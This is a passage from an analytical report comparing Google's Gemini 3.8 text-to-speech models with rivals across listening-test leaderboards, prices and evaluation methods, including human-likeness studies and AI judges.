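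Several of these differences may be due to chance. If the new scores are based on about as many decisive votes as 3.1 Flash TTS had in June, the margin of error on a difference between two systems would range from about 22 points in Arabic to 33 in Vietnamese. Flash TTS gained well over that margin in Japanese, Arabic and Mexican Spanish. Its gain in Vietnamese is borderline, and its gains in English, Brazilian Portuguese and Hindi are too small to distinguish from chance. Flash-Lite TTS clearly improved on the older model in Vietnamese, Arabic and Mexican Spanish, and probably in Brazilian Portuguese. Its 10-point loss in Hindi is within the margin of error.

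Flash TTS improved most in the languages where Google was already strongest. In VoiceArena's June analysis, 3.1 Flash TTS won its largest shares of decisive votes in Japanese and Arabic, and its smallest in English and Hindi, where competition was closer. 3.8 Flash TTS extended the lead in Japanese and Arabic but gained little in English and Hindi.

Google would also hold most of its first places in Voice Arena without the new models. In five of the seven languages, 3.1 Flash TTS already outscores every rival in Google's table, though by only 3 points in Mexican Spanish. Google needed a new model to come first only in English and Hindi, where Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 leads 3.1 Flash TTS by 17 and 18 points.

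A change of voice could account for part of any gain. Google's library grew from 30 voices to more than 2,000 with this release (Loupia, 2026, *Gemini 3.8*). If Voice Arena tested the new models with a voice the older one didn't have, listeners may have preferred the voice itself as well as how the model read the text. A test in which both generations copied the same recorded voice would separate the two causes.

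None of these tests covers most of the languages Google added. The older model supported just over 70 languages, while Flash TTS supports 130 and Flash-Lite TTS supports 101, so the tests don't measure speech quality in dozens of the new languages.

### The cheaper model against the dearer one

According to Deutscher, Google sells Flash TTS as the better-sounding, more expensive model and Flash-Lite TTS as the faster, cheaper one. Voice Arena's listeners don't consistently prefer Flash TTS. Flash-Lite TTS scores higher in English, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, where it would be expected to win 53% or 54% of the votes against Flash TTS. Flash TTS scores higher in the other four languages.

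Flash TTS leads by an average of 9 points across the seven languages, but Japanese accounts for the whole lead. In the other six, Flash-Lite TTS is ahead by an average of 3 points. The four-to-three split doesn't indicate a difference in quality, because two equally good models would split seven languages that way more than half the time. But the 80-point gap in Japanese is too large to attribute to chance. It gives Flash TTS an expected 61% of the votes, so a Japanese audiobook publisher has a good reason to pay for the more expensive model.

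The other two evaluators also found the two models close together. Flash TTS leads by 0.006 on Hume AI's index, and its largest lead on the narrower tests is 0.07 points, for human-like variation. Artificial Analysis ranked Flash TTS above Flash-Lite TTS in English on launch day, the reverse of Voice Arena's order. The rankings may differ because a particular voice suited one model better than the other.

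Voice Arena may also not measure the qualities that customers pay extra for. Google DeepMind recommends Flash TTS for voice design, two-speaker dialogue and keeping intonation and pace steady from sentence to sentence. In the June analysis, Voice Arena's listeners compared readings of single sentences, so they couldn't judge whether the pace drifts over a page. Hume AI's multispeaker test covers dialogue, but Flash TTS leads Flash-Lite TTS by only 0.04 points on it. Outside Japanese, the strongest reasons to choose Flash TTS are therefore voice design, which Flash-Lite TTS lacks, and the 29 additional languages.

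An earlier Gemini generation showed the same pattern more strongly. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in early August, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite TTS had 1,074 points, against 1,037 for 2.5 Flash TTS and 1,032 for 2.5 Pro TTS, which cost twice as much. The Lite model could have ranked anywhere from 30th to 41st, and the other two no higher than 52nd. Listeners clearly preferred the Lite model, so a customer can't assume that a higher tier of Gemini will sound better.

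### Price and speed

Google charges for input text and output audio, and the audio makes up nearly all of the bill. At 25 tokens per second, an hour of speech takes 90,000 audio tokens. At the older model's rate of $20 per million tokens, that hour costs $1.80, plus about a cent for the text. The new models are cheaper, but Google Cloud will double their prices on 1 January 2027.

| Model | Period | Price per million audio tokens | One hour of speech | One million characters of text |
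|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Flash TTS | current | $20 | $1.80 | $36.60 |
| 3.8 Flash TTS | to 31 December 2026 | $9 | $0.81 | $16.50 |
| 3.8 Flash TTS | from 1 January 2027 | $18 | $1.62 | $33.00 |
| 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | to 31 December 2026 | $6 | $0.54 | $11.00 |
| 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | from 1 January 2027 | $12 | $1.08 | $22.10 |

The last column uses Artificial Analysis's assumption that a voice reads 825 characters a minute, and counts four characters to each text token.

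Flash TTS costs 55% less than Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS in 2026, but will cost only 10% less from January 2027. For Flash-Lite TTS, the saving falls from 70% to 40%. A small customer would save little by choosing Flash-Lite TTS over Flash TTS. A ten-hour audiobook costs $8.10 with Flash TTS and $5.40 with Flash-Lite TTS, or $16.20 and $10.80 in 2027. A dubbing company that produces 10,000 hours a year would save $5,400 a year at the 2027 prices by choosing Flash-Lite TTS.

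Artificial Analysis lists 3.1 Flash TTS at $18.30 per million characters, half of Google's normal rate shown in the table. It bases such figures on batch pricing, a lower rate for jobs that don't need an immediate answer. But the $11 it listed for Flash-Lite TTS in September matches Google's normal introductory rate, with no batch discount. Comparing the two listed prices therefore makes Flash-Lite TTS look 40% cheaper than 3.1 Flash TTS, when it is 70% cheaper at normal rates.

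Google has published less about speed. On its product page, Google DeepMind calls the models "impressively fast" but gives no measurements, so the page doesn't show how much faster Flash-Lite TTS is than Flash TTS, or whether either is faster than 3.1 Flash TTS. Artificial Analysis measures speed in two ways. Throughput is the number of characters a system turns into speech per second, including download time. Time to first audio is the wait between sending the text and hearing a voice. If the first audio arrives after 100 milliseconds but starts with 250 milliseconds of silence, the wait counts as 350 milliseconds.

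Amazon's older Polly voices had the highest throughput in Artificial Analysis's November comparisons. Polly Standard led in the middle of the month with 879 characters per second, and Polly Neural led about two weeks later with 1,148. Both rates are more than 60 times as fast as speech, so throughput matters mainly to customers converting large libraries of text to audio. For a telephone agent, the time to first audio matters more, because the caller hears it as a pause before every reply.

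## What listening tests measure and what they miss

Most of the scores for the Gemini 3.8 models come from people who heard short clips and either graded them or picked a favourite. A high score shows that listeners liked the speech. It is weaker evidence that the speech sounds human or would suit a ten-hour audiobook or a telephone call.

### Synthetic voices against recordings of people

VOICE-H, a benchmark from Askable Labs, compares TTS systems with recordings of real people. The company took 100 passages of emotional speech from its archive of more than 40,000 recorded interviews and had each system read the transcripts. Listeners compared two versions of a passage at a time, rating both for naturalness, accuracy and emotional tone, then gave an overall preference and a written reason. For the first edition, in July 2026, 300 listeners made nearly 4,500 comparisons between nine systems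 and the original recordings. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS scored 1,101 points and the recordings scored 1,045.

Askable Labs (2026) has since added eight systems, including Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS. Its update of 13 October covers 15,217 English comparisons, with these four systems in front:

| System | Overall score in English |
|---|---|
| Eleven v4 | 1,109.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 1,107.1 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 1,105.5 |
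| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1,089.0 |

The human recordings ranked ninth of 18. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS ranked second of 14 systems in Spanish and fourth of 14 in French.

The order of the top four is uncertain. Each listener cast up to 20 votes on a single passage, so one person's taste or one odd passage can affect many votes. To account for this, Askable Labs recalculated the scores many times with random selections of listeners, and again with random selections of passages. Eleven v4's 2-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS ranged from −24 to 32 points in the first check and from −34 to 36 in the second. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS's lead over 3.1 Flash TTS isn't clearly above zero in any of the three languages. This is consistent with the Voice Arena result for English, where it scored only 10 points higher than its predecessor.

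The human recordings lost votes for reasons that have little to do with how human they sounded. The speakers were in ordinary interviews, sometimes with traffic or a crying baby in the background. Of 458 complaints about recording quality, 180 concerned the human clips, which lost 138 of those comparisons. The recordings also had the third-lowest accuracy score, even though the script came from them. Listeners probably marked them down for garbled words and unfamiliar accents. Many interviewees also described emotional events in a matter-of-fact tone, while the TTS systems performed the emotion. Askable Labs plans to use cleaner recordings of more natural conversations. For now, VOICE-H shows that the best systems beat an unrehearsed person on a poor microphone, but a trained narrator in a studio would be harder to beat.

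Askable Labs also reports that the clip on the right won 53.9% of decisive votes. By the usual Elo formula, that advantage equals about 27 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place. The company randomised the sides, which should cancel most of the effect, but did not correct the scores for it. *VOICE-H*, the company's leaderboard page, says the scores also rest on the assumption that votes from earlier rounds still apply. The October round could not test this because it repeated no earlier pairings.

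### Preference and human likeness

At the Interspeech conference in 2025, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, in *The State Of TTS*, put a different question to listeners. They played one clip at a time and had listeners decide whether a person or a machine was speaking. The share of a system's clips that listeners attribute to a person is its human fooling rate. The researchers recruited 135 native speakers of US English and also collected quality ratings from 0 to 100 with the MUSHRA method. These were some of the results when the systems imitated professional actors:

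| Speech | Clips judged human | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | 71.5% | 85.4 |
| Recordings of the actors | 70.7% | 74.8 |
| ElevenLabs | 69.9% | 80.4 |
| F5-TTS | 50.3% | 70.8 |
| XTTS | 41.8% | 76.6 |

XTTS, an open model, got a higher quality rating than the actors, but listeners took it for a person less than half the time. Both results can be true because a listener grading quality can reward a clear, pleasant reading despite a faint electronic sound, but that sound is enough to identify a machine. In a smaller follow-up test, a digital-sounding voice was the most common giveaway for open models.

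The researchers told listeners to watch for robotic sound, odd pauses and similar clues. People who aren't listening for these clues might be easier to fool. Listeners judged even the actors to be human only 71% of the time, so a system can match real speech on this test while scoring well below 100%. PlayHT and ElevenLabs had already matched real speech in 2025.

A more recent experiment used the same clips for both questions. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) used 120 replies that actors had improvised as customer-service staff. Six TTS systems spoke the same words, with eight voices each. Listeners heard the caller's previous remark and then two versions of the reply. One group chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and another chose the agent they would rather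 talk to.

Listeners picked the TTS system over the actor in 19% of trials when they judged human likeness, but in 36% when they judged whom they would rather talk to. Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 reached 49% on the second question, practically level with the actors. The systems also changed places. The table shows how often listeners would choose each of four systems over an average one:

| System | Sounds more like a real person | Preferred to talk to |
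|---|---|---|
| Rime Coda | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram Aura-2 | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs v4 Turbo | 51% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 33% | 49% |

Google's system sounded less human than most but was about average as a conversation partner. It is two generations older than the 3.8 models, which Girard and colleagues did not test, so the results provide little evidence of how human the new models sound. They show that the same systems can rank differently on a leaderboard if the question changes. ElevenLabs' rise could be due to chance, but the other three changes are too large to be explained that way.

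Girard and colleagues point out that a bored or curt agent may sound more human than an enthusiastic one but not be the one customers want. Their measurements fit this, since livelier pitch made listeners more likely to choose a voice to talk to but not more likely to judge it the more human one. Faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses helped on both questions.

No system matched the actors for human likeness in this experiment, but PlayHT and ElevenLabs had matched them in the fooling test a year earlier. The method probably explains much of the difference, because a synthetic clip may pass as human when heard alone and still sound like the less human of two clips. The material was also harder, since the actors were improvising a conversation.

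Girard and colleagues put every clip through a simulated telephone line, so the systems could not gain an advantage from cleaner sound. Sonic 3.6 only matched the actors in this experiment, whereas it clearly beat the human recordings in VOICE-H. Better sound quality therefore probably explains part of the systems' lead over people in VOICE-H, although the actors may also have been better speakers than the VOICE-H interviewees.

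### Faults in rating scales

Tests that ask for grades instead of votes have other problems. In a standard MUSHRA test, listeners hear a human recording labelled as the reference, then grade several versions of the same sentence against it. These include a hidden copy of the reference and an anchor, a deliberately degraded version that helps listeners use the scale consistently. Engineers designed the method for audio of intermediate quality. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it still works for good synthetic speech, using 246,000 ratings of three systems from 492 listeners in Hindi and Tamil.

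The best Tamil system scored 71, well below the human recording's 85. Yet other listeners slightly preferred the system when they compared the two without knowing which was which. The researchers call this reference-matching bias, meaning that listeners appear to mark a reading down for differing from the reference even when it is just as good. The Hindi anchor, a muffled copy of the human recording, outscored all three TTS systems, presumably because it kept the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

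The researchers also found that listeners interpreted the scale differently. Some seemed to care most about intonation and others about voice quality or digital noise, so the same clip could get very different grades. The researchers tried two remedies: leaving the reference unlabelled, and giving listeners a scoresheet on which they counted mispronunciations, skipped words and unnatural pauses, and rated qualities such as liveliness and rhythm. A formula turned the scoresheet entries into a score.

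| Version of the test | Human recording's lead over the best system, Hindi | Same lead, Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.5 | 13.8 |
| Unlabelled reference | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Scoresheet | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| Both changes | 3.0 | 4.9 |

The scoresheet cut the spread of the grades by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. This is limited evidence that the grades improved, because the formula gives each fault the same weight for every listener, whether or not the weights are right. Listeners could adjust their entries if the result seemed wrong, but did so in only 1.3% of cases.

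Hume AI's listeners graded clips without a labelled human version to compare them with, so they had less reason to penalise a reading that was unusual but good. But Hume AI had to decide how much each answer counts towards its index, which is the same kind of choice as setting the weights in the scoresheet's formula.

Pairwise tests avoid a rating scale but can't show whether the winner is any good. VoxClash, a speech leaderboard run by Deccan AI, therefore also lets listeners answer that both clips sound natural or that neither does. If two systems split the votes evenly, these answers help show whether both are good or both are bad.

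### Software as the judge

Automatic scoring is cheaper and easier to repeat. *EmergentTTS-Eval*, from the company Boson AI, builds on difficult sentences that people had selected for an earlier test suite, BASE-TTS. Researchers added more with the help of language models, bringing the total to 1,645. The sentences cover emotions, sighs and stutters, foreign words, complex syntax, questions, and hard-to-pronounce items such as web addresses and formulas. One system's readings of the full set last about seven hours.

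The main judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can process audio. It receives the text, scoring instructions for the category, and two readings in random order, one from the system under test and one from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. It gives each reading a mark from 0 to 3, explains its reasoning with timestamps, and names a winner or a tie. The system's win rate is then:

win rate = (wins + half the ties) / comparisons

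To check the judge, eight people compared 512 pairs of clips from eight systems and the same OpenAI baseline. The people's ranking and the model's had a rank correlation of 90.5%, where 100% would mean identical rankings. That sounds close, but the formula for n systems shows how much disagreement it allows:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

If the judge swapped first and second place, third and fourth, and so on, all eight systems would be one place off. The squared differences would add up to 8, and the correlation would be 1 − 48/504, or 90.5%. A judge with this score may separate good systems from bad ones and still be unable to pick the better of two neighbouring systems, the comparison that matters at the top of a leaderboard.

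Another judge in the same study, the open model Qwen 2.5 Omni, often failed to return a usable verdict and gave almost every system a win rate near 50%. The researchers describe its behaviour as close to random, yet its ranking had a correlation of 88.1% with the human one. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished between systems far more clearly, but it rated Hume AI's and Sesame's systems higher than the human judges did. The audio judges also sometimes reported pronunciation errors that weren't there. None of the speech systems came from Google, so the study provides no evidence on whether a Gemini judge would favour Gemini speech.

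Small differences in naturalness are especially hard for such judges to assess. *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a model's laughs, sighs and similar sounds. Human listeners found the new version more accurate but showed no clear preference on naturalness, whereas a language-model judge did.

Older automatic measures predict a listener's grade from the audio alone. Girard and colleagues tested three of them, UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA, on their customer-service clips. All three rated the human actors below every TTS system, although listeners found the actors the most human. Clips that scored higher on UTMOS or UTMOSv2 were less likely to win on human likeness, and none of the measures reliably predicted whom listeners would rather talk to.

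Other measures agree more closely with listeners. *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2026) compared 16 measures with more than 11,000 listener ratings. Only the paper's own measure had a rank correlation above 0.50 with listeners for every type of speech and every kind of rating, and 0.50 is a modest threshold for a measure meant to replace listeners.

Automation becomes more attractive as the number of systems and languages grows. Hugging Face launched its *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) on 30 September 2026 and describes it as scalable. It focuses on open-source models, in multiple languages and with cloned voices. Google's 3.8 models are outside that focus, so the leaderboard is more useful for choosing an open alternative to them than for checking Google's claims.

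### Narration, conversation and the choice of voice

The average English passage in VOICE-H has 645 characters, less than a minute of speech, while the 3.8 models can produce about 43 minutes at once. In *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (2025), Bailly, André and colleagues write that the pace and the pronunciation of names have to stay the same throughout a long text, but the delivery has to vary enough to hold the listener's interest. The voice also has to mark the change from narration to dialogue and between characters. A system that ends every sentence with the same fall in pitch might win many short comparisons but become tiresome after an hour. For long texts, Bailly and colleagues recommend tests that locate individual faults, rather than an average of listeners' overall opinions.

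Leaderboards give a system the whole text before it starts speaking, but in live conversation it may have to start before the sentence is complete. The International Telecommunication Union recommends keeping the one-way delay on a call below 400 milliseconds. Bailly and colleagues estimate that this leaves room to look only one or two words ahead, even if every other part of the system works instantly. People also adapt as they talk, for example by raising their voices in a noisy station or reacting to a puzzled listener. A recording can't adapt, whether it comes from a person or a machine, so Bailly and colleagues object to treating recordings as the gold standard for human speech.

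Girard and colleagues made their test more like a real call by letting listeners hear the caller before the reply. The TTS systems, however, generated each reply from its text alone. A model that can use the earlier conversation, or a direction from the developer, might produce a more suitable tone.

Even in short clips, listeners care a lot about whether the delivery suits the script. In VOICE-H, emotional tone predicted their overall preference best, with a weight of 46%, against 35% for naturalness and 19% for accuracy. The same person gave all these ratings, though, so a listener who liked a clip may have rated it higher on everything. In written comments, listeners complained 1,128 times about flat delivery, 500 times about the wrong emotion and 452 times about too much emotion. When Eleven v4 lost, listeners called it dramatic or over the top in 34 comments and flat in 6. For Gemini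 3.8 Flash TTS, there were 13 comments of each kind. A game studio might accept Eleven v4's exaggerated delivery, but a bank would probably want to avoid it.

In the experiment by Girard and colleagues, voices from the same system differed about three-quarters as much as the systems differed from each other. Deepgram's voices varied most in human likeness. A Deepgram voice one standard deviation better than the company's average voice would win about 70% of votes against that average voice. Google's eight voices hardly differed in human likeness, at least in Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS.

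In *EmergentTTS-Eval*, the win rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio on emotional text rose from 62% to 89% when its voice was switched from Alloy to Ballad. Hume AI's July rankings, which use one default voice per system, are therefore more sensitive to the choice of voice than those of Artificial Analysis's Controlled Voice Arena.

In *What's Wrong with TTS Evaluation* (2026), the practitioner altsoph argues that choosing between suppliers, tracking progress between versions and investigating a customer's complaint each need a different test procedure. A publisher choosing between Flash TTS and Eleven v4, for example, could have both models read a full chapter of the book in the voices it plans to use.

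### The case for blind votes

Preference tests can be useful even though votes don't measure everything. TTS Arena, a public leaderboard, hides the systems' names until visitors have voted, so a famous brand gains no advantage. The two systems being compared read the same line, so neither can win because its text was easier or more interesting. According to TTS Arena, word error rate shows whether speech is intelligible but not whether it sounds alive.

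The VOICE-H comments on Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS support that argument. Listeners criticised its hesitations 40 times in 1,631 appearances, compared with 14 times in 1,630 for Eleven v4. One French listener complained that the pauses at commas were too long and too emphatic. Such pauses do not change the transcript, so they would not affect the word error rate.

Listeners also penalize wrong words when they vote, as they did in Voice Arena's June analysis. VOICE-H listeners excused 274 of the 609 mispronunciations they mentioned, usually because they liked the voice or its emotion, but they held wrong or missing words against a system in 255 of 326 mentions.
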